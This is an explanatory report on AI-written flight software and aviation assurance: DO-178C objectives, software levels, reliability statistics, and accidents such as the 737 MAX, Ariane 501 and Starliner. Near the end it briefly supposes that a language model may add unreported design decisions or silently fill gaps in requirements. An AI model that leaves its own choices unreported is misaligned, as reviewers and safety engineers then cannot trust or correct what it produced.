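# AI-written software in aviation and spaceflight: whether it can be trusted and what assurance standards require

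## What is flight software, and what does it mean for AI to write it?

Flight software is software that runs on board an aircraft, launcher or spacecraft and helps operate it. Engineers have usually written it by hand or generated it from design diagrams. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now write a large share of ordinary software, and nothing technical stops a developer from using one to write flight software. Whether the result can be trusted depends partly on how well the models program, and at least as much on assurance, the planned work that gives people justified confidence that software does what it must and does nothing harmful.

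The consequences of an error in flight software range from the deaths of everyone on board to a minor inconvenience for a mechanic. In a fly-by-wire airliner, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, whose software calculates many times a second how far to move each control surface. An error in that software can crash the aircraft. The same airliner carries software that logs faults, such as a sticking valve or an overheating pump, for mechanics to read after landing. If the log loses an entry, a mechanic spends longer looking for the fault. Radio signals may take minutes or hours to reach a distant spacecraft, so its fault protection software has to detect a failure, switch off whatever equipment it must, turn the solar panels to the Sun and wait for instructions from Earth. There is usually no crew to harm, but if the software stops the engine halfway through the only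 burn planned for entering orbit, the mission is over.

### The ground-spoiler function

Take a small invented function, simpler than anything on a real airliner, that controls the ground spoilers. These are panels on top of the wing that rise after touchdown. They destroy the wing's lift, so that the aircraft's weight settles on its wheels and the brakes can grip. The function raises them when the pilot has armed the system and either of two signals shows that the aircraft is on the ground:

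```c
deploy = armed && (weight_on_wheels || wheels_spinning);
```

In the programming language C, `&&` means "and" and `||` means "or". The designer accepts either signal because each can come late. After a gentle touchdown, the wings still carry much of the aircraft's weight, so the switches in the landing gear may not close at once. On a flooded runway, the tyres can skim across the water without spinning up.

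Pilots raise some wing panels partway in flight to slow down or descend. If all of them deployed fully on final approach, when the aircraft is flying slowly with little lift to spare and too little height to recover, it would drop to the ground short of the runway, probably killing many of those on board. If the panels instead stayed down after landing, the aircraft would need more runway to stop and might run off the end. Deployment in the air is the worse failure, so it determines how carefully the developer must treat this one line of code.

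### The claim that AI could write it

The case for giving such work to an AI starts with how much code AI already writes at the companies that develop it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. The 80% figure counts lines that went into production and that the company can attribute to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

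Other reports also describe heavy use of AI to write code. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) describes engineers at both companies who had stopped writing code themselves, including Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in 2024, according to *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (Semafor, 2026). In October, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (Ducellier, 2026), an article on Anthropic's stock-market filing, put that company's AI-written share at 90%.

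These figures describe the companies' own software, so applying them to aircraft requires an inference. The models write production code for demanding employers, and flight software is also code, written in ordinary programming languages and with many short functions, so the models could perhaps write it too. This argument has some merit. Any current coding model could easily write the spoiler function, and Anthropic describes much harder work. In one incident, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and very little explanation, and in about two hours Claude traced the crashes to a single obscure debugging flag, reproduced them and confirmed a fix.

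But the share of lines written by AI doesn't measure how often the code is wrong. Anthropic also reports that in May 2026 Claude completed 76% of the most open-ended tasks without needing correction, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another instance of Claude. Flight functions, unlike these tasks, come with written requirements, so the 76% hardly predicts whether Claude would do better or worse on the spoilers. The setting also differs. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. That is an impressive repair, but it also shows that Anthropic's business can tolerate errors for a while and fix them later.

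### AI-written code, learned components and code generators

The phrase "AI in the cockpit" often covers technologies that have little in common for the people who must approve them. The spoiler function could be developed in any of three ways.

AI-written code is ordinary source code that a language model produces during development. The model may write it on request or work as a coding agent, which can also edit files and run programs by itself. An engineer gives the model the spoiler requirement in English, gets back the line of C, then compiles it and loads it into the aircraft's computer. The model does not run on the aircraft and cannot change the code once it is loaded.

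A learned component is a trained model that runs on board the aircraft or spacecraft. To detect touchdown this way, a designer would train a neural network on recordings from thousands of landings and install it. The network's behaviour would depend on a large set of numbers adjusted during training. No single number stands for "armed" or "weight on wheels", so a reviewer could not check the network line by line against the requirement. Regulators are developing separate guidance for such components.

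Rule-based code generators are much older than coding models. The engineer draws the logic as a diagram, which for the spoiler requirement is an "or" symbol that feeds an "and" symbol, and the generator translates each symbol into code by fixed rules. With the same version and settings, the same diagram yields the same code every time, and an engineer can trace each line back to its symbol. A language model guarantees neither. It may write different code when given the spoiler requirement a second time, and no table of rules explains the difference. Experience with generators is therefore a poor guide to how far engineers can rely on a language model as a tool.

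The code itself is a different matter, because AI-written code has every property that makes handwritten code open to checking. Suppose that the model leaves out the brackets:

```c
deploy = armed && weight_on_wheels || wheels_spinning;
```

C applies "and" before "or", so this version raises the spoilers whenever the wheels are spinning, even if the pilot hasn't armed them. Wheels can keep spinning for a while after take-off. A reviewer who knows C can see the mistake by reading the line. A tester can find it by trying all eight combinations of the three yes-or-no inputs, two of which produce the wrong answer. Once the engineers have put the brackets back, they can freeze the code. They store that version under a part number and load identical copies into every aircraft of the type, and the logic stays the same until somebody deliberately changes it.

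None of this depends on who or what wrote the line. But the author may affect how many mistakes there are, what kind they are and how easily a reviewer overlooks them, all of which researchers can measure.

### From airworthiness rule to software level

An aviation authority certifies software only as part of the design of an aircraft, engine or propeller. Certification is the authority's formal finding that the design meets the airworthiness rules.

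1. The airworthiness rules set the safety that the aircraft as a whole must achieve. For large aeroplanes they require that the worse the effect of a failure, the less likely it must be. Outside the rules for engines, the US regulations do not refer directly to software.
2. In the system safety assessment, the manufacturer's engineers go through the aircraft's functions and ask what would happen if each one stopped working, or worked at the wrong moment. For the spoilers they would write down at least "fails to deploy after landing" and "deploys in flight".
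3. The engineers grade each of these failures by its severity, from "no effect" to "catastrophic".
4. The worst failure to which the software could contribute fixes its software level, a grade from E to A. Level A is the strictest.
5. The developer produces the evidence that the level calls for, and the authority decides whether to accept it.

| Worst effect of a failure | What it means | Software level |
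|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | A |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety or of the crew's ability to cope; serious or fatal injuries among passengers | B |
| Major | A significantly smaller safety margin or heavier workload for the crew; perhaps minor injuries | C |
| Minor | A slightly smaller margin or heavier workload, such as a routine change of flight plan | D |
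| No effect | No consequence for safety, operation or workload | E |

Software levels don't depend on the length or difficulty of the code. The spoiler function is a single line but belongs at Level A, assuming nothing else on the aircraft would hold the panels down, while a maintenance log may run to thousands of lines and be Level D or E. Even if an AI could write the entire log without trouble, the authority would see that as very little evidence that it was fit to write the spoiler line.

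Developers normally follow DO-178C to produce this evidence. The US standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE prepared it together, and it is called ED-12C in Europe. It consists largely of objectives, which are the results a developer has to show at each level. DO-178C is an industry document with no legal force of its own. Its standing in the United States comes from *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), an advisory circular known as AC 20-115D, in which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognizes it as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing that airborne software complies with the regulations.

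AC 20-115D is not mandatory, and an applicant may propose another way of showing compliance. A separate FAA circular, *Alternatives to RTCA/DO-178B for Software in Airborne Systems and Equipment* (2011), covers this option. It dates from the time of DO-178C's predecessor but is still active. A developer could in principle build a wholly new argument for code from a language model, but would then have to persuade the authority without an agreed standard for judging it. Applicants who take the usual route must follow AC 20-115D in all applicable respects. They must meet every objective for the assigned level, even if the code came from a model with an excellent record elsewhere, and let the FAA see the supporting data on request.

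The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a matching text, *AMC 20-115D*, which it harmonised with the American circular as far as practicable. EASA also allows other means of compliance if they ensure an equivalent level of software safety and the agency approves them.

The FAA issued its circular years before language models could write useful programs, and it recognises supplements to DO-178C only for development from models (design diagrams), object-oriented programming and formal methods (mathematical proof). But one of its provisions may still affect companies that adopt coding agents. A developer with established DO-178B processes may keep using them for new software only if neither the processes nor the development environment changes significantly. It would be hard to argue that having an AI write the code is an insignificant change, so the developer would probably have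 to bring its processes up to DO-178C before any AI-written code could count towards an approval.

Spacecraft have no general equivalent of this chain of certification. What their developers must show depends mostly on the customer's contract, the conditions of a launch licence and the requirements of agencies such as NASA.

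## Why is code that usually works not good enough for flight?

Companies can accept ordinary software that works nearly all the time because they can repair it when it fails. Aviation authorities cannot approve flight software on that basis, for two reasons. The worst failures must be so rare that no practical amount of testing could confirm they are rare enough. Code can also meet its requirements exactly and still cause an accident if those requirements are wrong.

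### One failure in a billion flight hours

The rules for large aeroplanes require every catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable". The FAA's advisory circular on this rule, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines that as not expected to occur during the whole operational life of all aircraft of the type. When engineers quantify this, they use an average probability of about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour.

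A failure condition is a dangerous state of the aircraft's systems, such as "the ground spoilers deploy in flight". The cause may be a broken switch, a short circuit, a software error or a combination of these. The limit applies to each condition separately and dates back to Concorde. The British authority wanted the combined probability of all an aircraft's catastrophic failure conditions to stay below one in ten million per hour. Analysing every hazard to show this proved impractical, so the authority assumed that there were at most a hundred such conditions and gave each a hundredth of the total, or one in a billion per hour. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982. It warns that the figure is not a goal for accident rates and that meeting it is not enough. The manufacturer must also show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe.

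A limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is less strict than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that a failure this rare still has about a one-in-ten chance of happening at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft also has many systems that could fail this badly, so the chance that at least one of them will is higher.

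For hardware, engineers can often build up such a number from parts. They know from service how often a switch sticks, and if two switches fail independently, they can multiply the two probabilities. But software doesn't wear out. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that a program either meets its specification or doesn't, from the day it is loaded. Its failures look random only because its inputs arrive in an unpredictable order. The spoiler line without its brackets goes wrong whenever the wheels spin while the system is not armed, so its failure rate is the rate at which that combination occurs in operation. This fault would probably appear on the first take-off, but one that needed a rarer combination could stay hidden for decades.

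DO-178C therefore assigns no failure rate to software. The committees that wrote its predecessors looked for a way to set one but decided that no method of the time was trustworthy enough, according to a passage Littlewood and Strigini quote. The software level determines how much evidence the developer must produce, but nobody turns that evidence into a probability. The FAA explains that engineers can test a simple system exhaustively but a complex one has too many states, so the applicant may rely on a disciplined development process instead.

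According to *Design for Validation*, Brian Perry, then head of avionics and electrical systems at the British Civil Aviation Authority, admitted that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified.

### How much testing would it take?

Suppose that engineers run a program for T hours in realistic conditions and it never fails. If its true failure rate is λ per hour and failures arrive independently, the chance of such a clean run is e^(−λT). Statisticians take as the 95% upper bound the rate at which a run that long would stay clean only one time in twenty:

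e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / T ≈ 3 / T

After a thousand hours without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident only that the program fails less than three times per thousand hours. To be equally confident that it fails less than once per billion hours, they need about three billion hours without a failure.

| Worst effect of the failure | Allowed probability per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | On one aircraft flying without a break |
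|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | about 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months |
| Major | about 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| Hazardous | about 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| Catastrophic | about 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than three centuries to accumulate the test hours in the table's bottom row. One failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. Repairing the fault doesn't undo this increase, because the repair can introduce a worse fault. For software near the top of the table, such as an AI-written maintenance log, a developer could establish that it was reliable enough with a few months of testing alone.

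Butler and Finelli used a slightly stricter target, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, and calculated how long a tester would wait on average to see a single failure at that rate. The wait is about 1.1 million years when testing one copy of the system, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies. They then examined the obvious ways to shorten the wait.

Programmers usually fix each fault as a test reveals it, and "reliability growth" models predict how reliable a program will become by extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which one program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after the first repair to under 0.08% after the sixth, and assumed that this trend would continue. A flight-control program that reads ten inputs a second must fail on no more than about three inputs in a million billion. They estimated that programmers would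 have to remove 23 faults to meet that requirement, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The same calculation gave between 45,000 and 680,000 years for the other five programs in the experiment.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that the waiting time grows so steeply because faults that cause frequent failures turn up early, and testers rarely encounter the ones that remain. They cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

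Another shortcut is to test faster than real time. Butler and Finelli's formula gives a testing time of 16 days for a program that needs one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, but over a million years for a flight-control program that needs ten inputs a second. Computers have since become much faster, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that engineers can now simulate very long periods of operation. But the engineers then have to trust both the simulator and the program that checks each answer. An error in either could hide a failure however many hours they simulate.

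Engineers usually guard against hardware failures with redundancy, so developers have tried having separate teams write programs from the same specification and letting the programs vote on the output. If two versions each failed independently once in 100,000 hours, both would fail together once in ten billion hours. In experiments, versions failed together more often than independence would predict, because programmers make similar mistakes and some inputs are hard for everyone. Testers would need as much running time as before to measure how strongly the failures of two versions are related.

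This arithmetic does not apply to the spoiler function by itself, because it has no memory and eight tests cover everything it can do. Most flight software, however, depends on timing, earlier inputs and many other programs. Even for the spoilers, the eight tests cannot show whether the weight signal is true whenever the aircraft is on the ground.

### What a good record can add

Engineers usually know something about a program before they test it. They may know who wrote it, how it was developed and how similar programs have performed, and Bayesian statistics lets them combine such beliefs with test results. Littlewood and Strigini first consider an observer with no prior opinion. After a program has run for t₀ hours without failure, that observer should put the chance of another t hours without failure at t₀ / (t₀ + t). A thousand failure-free hours therefore give even odds on another thousand,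 and even odds on a billion require a billion. In another of their examples, an assessor who wants even odds on a million failure-free hours, but can test for only a thousand, must more or less believe in those odds before the test begins.

Such a belief might come from the code author's record on other projects. People make this argument for AI when they point to the code it already writes, and the 1993 paper deals with a version of it. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its projects so far, and the observer started without an opinion, the chance that the next project succeeds is (n + 1) / (n + 2). Ten successes leave a one-in-twelve chance of failure. A language model can build up a much larger n than any team of people, and ten thousand successes would leave only about a one-in-ten-thousand chance of failure.

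But success here means that the software reached the required reliability, and confirming that for each of ten thousand programs would require the same testing that is infeasible for one. The old projects must also resemble the new one. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no accepted way to measure such a resemblance, even between an automatic landing system and a fly-by-wire system, which have more in common than an online service and a spoiler controller.

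Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, offer a more hopeful account. They start from the probability that the software contains no dangerous fault at all. Call this p, and let q be the chance that faulty software fails on any one flight. The probability of n flights without a failure is then

p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

The second term shrinks as the number of flights, n, grows, but the first stays the same. If the authority is justifiably 99% confident that the software is free of dangerous faults, there is at least a 99% chance that it never fails, however long the fleet flies.

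An authority also has to consider that the software may be faulty. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows how to find the worst prediction consistent with what an assessor is willing to assert. Suppose that p, the probability that the software is free of faults, is 90%, and that the aircraft has made 1,000 test flights without a failure. Even with the least favourable value of q, the probability that faulty software fails on a given flight, the chance of no failure is about 97% over the next 1,000 flights and about 93% over the next 10,000. A 7% risk of catastrophe would still be far too high. If p is 99.99%, the risk over those 10,000 flights falls to about 7 in 100,000.

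Rushby and colleagues use this model to explain how certification can work even though the authority cannot have evidence for the whole life of an aircraft type when it approves it. The authority needs only enough confidence for perhaps the first six months of a small fleet. If those months pass without failure, they support confidence in the next six months of a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes how researchers have since applied the idea to self-driving cars. Researchers have also identified cases in which road testing could never show the desired reliability.

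The calculation depends on how p is estimated. In 2014 Rushby and his co-authors could only propose asking certifiers what value they would give to software that had met particular DO-178C objectives, or counting how many such systems had never failed. The calculation also treats flights as independent, and Salako and Muhammad cite work in which small departures from that assumption changed the results significantly. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. A high value of p has to rest on evidence about the specific program that will fly. An AI's general record can give engineers a reason to try using it to write flight software, but it provides very little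 of the confidence they need in the finished program.

### What do measures of AI report?

The best-known measures of AI do not show whether its code is reliable enough for flight. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on its new, harder tasks. It is striking that a model can do more than three working days of human work by itself, but a model with that horizon also fails at tasks of that length half the time.

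FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, comes closer to a working standard. It grades AI-written changes by whether a project's maintainers would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 49.1%, in the comparison Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, November 2026) tested the consistency of 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of each question, their average fell to 86%. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, so the exam hardly tests the skills needed for spoiler logic. But the drop shows how unreliable a model with a good single-try score can be.

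None of these scores can be converted into a failure rate in service. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) explains that the chance that software fails is at most the chance that it is imperfect multiplied by the chance that imperfect software fails in use. A coding benchmark can at best help estimate the first factor, and only for programs like those in the benchmark and if its graders notice every fault. Its sample is also too small. The 3/T rule applies to tasks as well as hours, so a model that got all 544 tasks right would have shown only that it errs on fewer than about one in 180. Showing a rate below one in ten thousand would take some 30,000 faultless programs in a row.

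The second factor, how often a flight will supply the input that triggers the fault, depends on the aircraft, and benchmark scores don't measure it. Two programs with one fault each can count equally as failures on a benchmark, even if one would go wrong on every take-off and the other once in a thousand years. Benchmarks built from aerospace tasks are closer to real flight software but have the same limit.

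For the same reason, critics cannot use a low score as proof that AI-written flight software would be dangerous. A benchmark usually grades code as the model submitted it, whereas an aircraft runs code that engineers have reviewed, tested and corrected. Some criticisms of AI's reliability also concern uses other than writing code. *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026) argues that benchmark scores have risen without any guarantee of performance, and that a model may give different outputs for the same input. That is a serious objection to running the model on board, but not to using source code that no longer changes.

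No one has measured the failure rate of human-written code to one in a billion either. Failures that rare are hard to measure no matter who wrote the code, so authorities ask for evidence about the software rather than the author's skill. Unlike testing, a mathematical proof can cover every possible input, but only for the property that someone chose to write down.

### When the code is right and the requirement is wrong

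Rushby calls software correct if it meets its written requirements, and perfect if it never causes a safety failure, which means that it meets the requirements its designers *should* have written. Several of the best-known accidents involved software that was correct but not perfect.

The Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw as Lufthansa Flight 2904 in 1993 had spoiler logic very like the invented function. Once the pilots had armed the spoilers, the computers would raise them if each main landing-gear leg carried at least 6.3 tonnes or if the wheels turned faster than 72 knots. The crew expected a crosswind and wind shear, so they came in fast and put the right wheels down first. The wing was still carrying much of the aircraft's weight, the left leg carried none of it, and the tyres skimmed over the water on the runway without spinning up. Neither condition was true for about nine seconds,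 until the left wheels touched. The spoilers and reverse thrust came too late to keep the aircraft from running off the end of the runway. It struck an embankment and burned, and two of the 70 people on board died.

In the terms of the worked example, `armed` was true and both ground signals were false, so `deploy` was false, as required. A better programmer would have written the same line. The Polish investigators listed the crew's decisions first among the causes and the braking design as a contributing factor. The software fix lowered the weight threshold, which is a change to the requirement.

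Boeing added a function called MCAS to the 737 MAX to push the aircraft's nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. MCAS read that angle from one sensor. It could move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, and if the reading stayed high, it could start again seconds after the pilots had corrected it. On Lion Air Flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, a false reading triggered MCAS repeatedly until the crews lost control. The two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

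MCAS worked as Boeing's engineers had specified, but they had made a mistake in the safety assessment. They had graded an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major" because they assumed pilots would recognise it and react within seconds. The ban on single failures applies to catastrophic conditions, so the "major" grade allowed them to rely on one sensor. The FAA's 2024 circular implements an instruction from the US Congress that manufacturers should clearly document how quickly they expect pilots to respond.

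The spoiler line has the same weakness. Pilots arm the spoilers before they land. If the weight switch then sticks in the "on ground" position during the approach, `armed` is true and one of the two ground signals is true, so the code raises the spoilers in the air. A single broken switch could crash the aircraft even though the C code implements the requirement correctly. To prevent this, a model would have to question the requirement, which takes knowledge of how the switches fail and when pilots arm the system. This is a safety engineer's work, and a good coding score is poor evidence that a model can do it.

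In 1996, the first Ariane 5 launcher, flight 501, broke up less than a minute after its main engine ignited. Its engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4, including a routine for aligning the sensors on the launch pad. The routine kept running for a while after lift-off, although Ariane 5 no longer needed it. It converted a number related to sideways speed into a 16-bit integer, which could hold values only up to 32,767. Ariane 5 picked up sideways speed much faster than Ariane 4, and the number exceeded that limit. The guidance computer shut down, as it was designed to do after such an error. The backup, running identical software, had just shut down for the same reason. The main computer then treated diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits.

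The programmers had protected four of the seven vulnerable conversions and deliberately left three, including this one, unprotected to save computing time, after an analysis that was sound for Ariane 4. A better coder might have added the few extra instructions needed to keep the number within range. But the requirements for the guidance system did not include Ariane 5's trajectory, so a coder working from them, human or machine, would have had no particular reason to doubt the old analysis. The software had also flown well for years on a launcher that seemed similar enough, which illustrates Littlewood and Strigini's point about resemblance.

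In December 2019, Boeing's Starliner capsule made its first test flight, without a crew. It read the time from its Atlas V rocket too early in the countdown, which set its mission clock about 11 hours off. After separation, the software fired the thrusters as if the capsule were in a different phase of the mission, using so much propellant that Starliner could not go on to the space station. While the capsule was in orbit, engineers searched for other errors and found one in the sequence for discarding the service module. The module might have bumped into the capsule, so they sent up a correction before the landing.

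Better programming could well have helped here. NASA traced both defects to the design and coding phase and said that testing before the flight should have revealed them. Boeing had tested the mission in separate segments instead of running it continuously from launch to docking. An AI might have avoided these mistakes or made similar ones, but a continuous test would probably have exposed the clock error no matter who wrote the code.

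**The Airbus A320 recall, 2025.** On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command from its pilots, injuring several people on board. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls depend on. In late November it called for immediate action on about 6,000 aircraft. Most needed only to have the previous software version restored in one flight-control computer, but some older ones needed new hardware.

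The older version was an acceptable remedy, so the software evidently affected how well the computer handled corrupted data. But a reviewer who checked only the logic would assume that a stored value changes only when the program changes it. A better coder would have helped only if someone had also required the program to handle corrupted values and had tested it by corrupting them.

Five cases chosen because they are famous are weak evidence of how common such errors are. Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory made a systematic count in *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (1993). She examined 387 software errors that engineers had found while integrating and testing two spacecraft, 134 on Voyager and 253 on Galileo. About half, 197, could have endangered the spacecraft, and only three of those were coding mistakes inside a single module.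 Most of the dangerous errors came from requirements that didn't match what the spacecraft needed, or from misunderstandings about how the software would interact with the rest of the system. Rushby similarly traced essentially all flight software failures in aircraft incident reports to faulty requirements, and none to programming errors.

Lutz's count includes only errors that survived until late testing, and Rushby's only those that reached service. Programmers had made many more coding mistakes but removed them earlier. The counts are therefore evidence that existing checks catch coding mistakes well and mistaken requirements badly, not that flight code is easy to write. An AI that codes more accurately than people would mainly strengthen the part of the process that already works. But if the checks have been tailored to human mistakes, an AI that makes unfamiliar kinds of mistakes could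 weaken that part.

### Has certified software ever brought down an airliner?

The safety record of DO-178C is a strong argument for the standard. Levy and Perl (2026) state in *Bounding the Black Box* that there are no recorded crashes of commercial aircraft "attributed to a failure in software developed and certified under this standard". Rushby similarly wrote in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had been ascribed to software error.

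Whether the claim is true depends on what counts as a software failure. If it means code that departed from its requirements, none of the airliner crashes described here contradicts the claim, because the computers at Warsaw and on the 737 MAX behaved as specified. The two 737 MAX crashes do contradict it if the term also covers software that behaved as specified and helped to crash the aircraft. Rushby wrote seven years before the first of those crashes, but Levy and Perl wrote after both, so their statement is true only under the first definition.

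In the narrow sense, code works if it does what the system's designers asked of it. That is a fair test of programmers, and largely of DO-178C too, since the standard is mostly concerned with the same question. It matters less to the passengers. Passing that test would not make an AI-written version of MCAS any safer, because the software could have met every requirement and still caused the same kind of crash.

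A record without crashes doesn't show that software fails no more than once in a billion hours. By 2011, software had played a part in several serious incidents and one accident with serious injuries, and the programs involved had flown far less than a billion hours. Rushby therefore suspected that the true failure rate of recent software was nearer one in ten million hours, or worse. He also supposed that extensive testing on whole aircraft would expose any program that failed more than once in a thousand hours. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a rough estimate, based on plausible guesses, of a one in ten thousand chance that a Level A program is imperfect.

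Rushby also doubted that the standard deserved all the credit for the good record. Few companies build these systems, and most have done so for decades. Aircraft designs change slowly, investigators study every accident, and manufacturers such as Boeing and Airbus used to watch their suppliers closely. In 2011 he was already worried that companies were outsourcing software work to firms without that experience. A company that replaced its veteran programmers with a language model would still have to meet the same DO-178C objectives, but with fewer people who remember why the old requirements were written as they were.

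## What does the aviation software standard require of code?

Under DO-178C, a developer must show that software does what its requirements specify and nothing else. RTCA and EUROCAE finished the standard in 2011. It is still the current edition, and EUROCAE offered a training course on it, *ED-12C Aviation Software Standards*, in 2026. The standard sets objectives and describes activities that can help a developer meet them. In *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the argument that the objectives imply. They note that the activities are only suggestions, so a developer may plan different ones if the certification authority approves.

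How many objectives apply depends on the software level:

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing independence | Parts of the code that tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Statements, decisions and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Statements and decisions |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Statements |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | None |
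| E | No effect | 0 | 0 | None |

Holloway and Graydon's level-by-level comparison agrees with these figures for the step from C to B, which adds seven objectives and raises the number requiring independence by 13. Level E has no objectives because software at that level cannot affect the aircraft's safety or operation (*A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development*, 2025).

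Independence means that someone or something other than the author verifies an item. At Levels C and D, only quality assurance must be independent, so programmers may review their own code. At Levels A and B, someone else must check that the source code complies with its requirements.

### Plans and high-level requirements

The developer starts by writing five plans. In one, the developer tells the authority how it intends to meet the objectives. The others cover development, verification, configuration management and quality assurance. If an AI will write code, the developer would have to state in the plans which items the AI will write, who will check them and whether the model needs tool qualification.

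From Level C upward, the developer must also adopt written standards for requirements, design and code. *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) stresses that AI-written code must comply with them like any other code, and gives the example of MISRA C++, a set of rules for using C++ in critical systems. A coding standard might require brackets wherever `&&` and `||` meet in one expression. The faulty spoiler line, which lacks those brackets, would break that rule, and an automatic checker could flag it before anyone ran a test.

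Next, engineers turn the system requirements into high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. The spoilers might need only one: "The software shall command deployment if, and only if, the system is armed and at least one ground signal is true." From Level D up, the developer must show that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, trace to them, and are accurate and consistent. From Level C up, they must also be verifiable, and from Level B up, they must be compatible with the computer that will run the software.

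A university project shows how much these checks can find. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (Zrelli, Misson and colleagues, 2025) describes developing drone software to Level B objectives, though the team did not complete the integration phase. They translated their requirements into a logical model and had a program search it for counterexamples. The requirements did not contradict each other, but the program found a case in which the software would recognise a collision threat and never start a manoeuvre. The team had not specified when to begin manoeuvring or which of several threats took priority, so they rewrote the two requirements involved and added two more. A reviewer who had not drafted the requirements then checked all 16 against a checklist and still found defects, including a requirement that nobody could have verified as written.

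A programmer who received the original version might have asked about the gap or guessed how to fill it. A language model might reply with a question too, but if it guessed, its code would look just as finished as if nothing had been missing. An AI could also draft the requirements, which would have to pass the same checks. But a model that did both jobs might misread the system's purpose, write that misreading into the requirements and then implement them correctly. Holloway and Graydon warn that DO-178C alone would not serve a community in which developers write their own requirements, because code that correctly implements a bad requirement satisfies the standard.

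Engineers also make decisions that the system requirements leave open. For example, if a landing-gear switch can flicker, a programmer might make the software wait until the weight signal has been true for half a second. That choice becomes a "derived requirement", and the developer must report it to the engineers doing the safety assessment, who need to know about it because the delay lengthens the landing run. A programmer usually knows that they have made such a decision, but a model may add the delay without mentioning it, so somebody has to search AI-written code for unreported decisions.

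### From design to object code

The developer then designs an architecture, which divides the program into parts and defines how they exchange data. For Level C and stricter levels, the developer also writes low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. For the spoilers, these might require the function to run every 20 milliseconds and to treat a signal marked invalid as false.

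A language model can turn high-level requirements directly into C, which makes it tempting to skip writing separate low-level requirements. DO-178C allows this, but the high-level requirements then also count as low-level requirements and must meet the objectives for both. The developer may also have to justify having only one layer. Long before coding models existed, some applicants merged the two layers to save work, discovered late in the project that they could not show compliance, and had to redo some of the work.

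Reviewers then check that the source code complies with the low-level requirements and the architecture, follows the coding standard, and is accurate and consistent. They do not expect every engineer to write the same code. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) gives the example of a requirement to set x to twice y, which one engineer may write as `2 * y`, another as `y + y` and a third as `y / 0.5`. That a model may write different code when asked twice is therefore not a problem in itself, but the reviewer has to examine the version that will fly. In another example from the tutorial, a program decides that a traffic light is red either by checking the red lamp or by checking that the green and yellow lamps are off. The two versions give the same result unless all three lamps fail, in which case only the second decides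 that the light is red.

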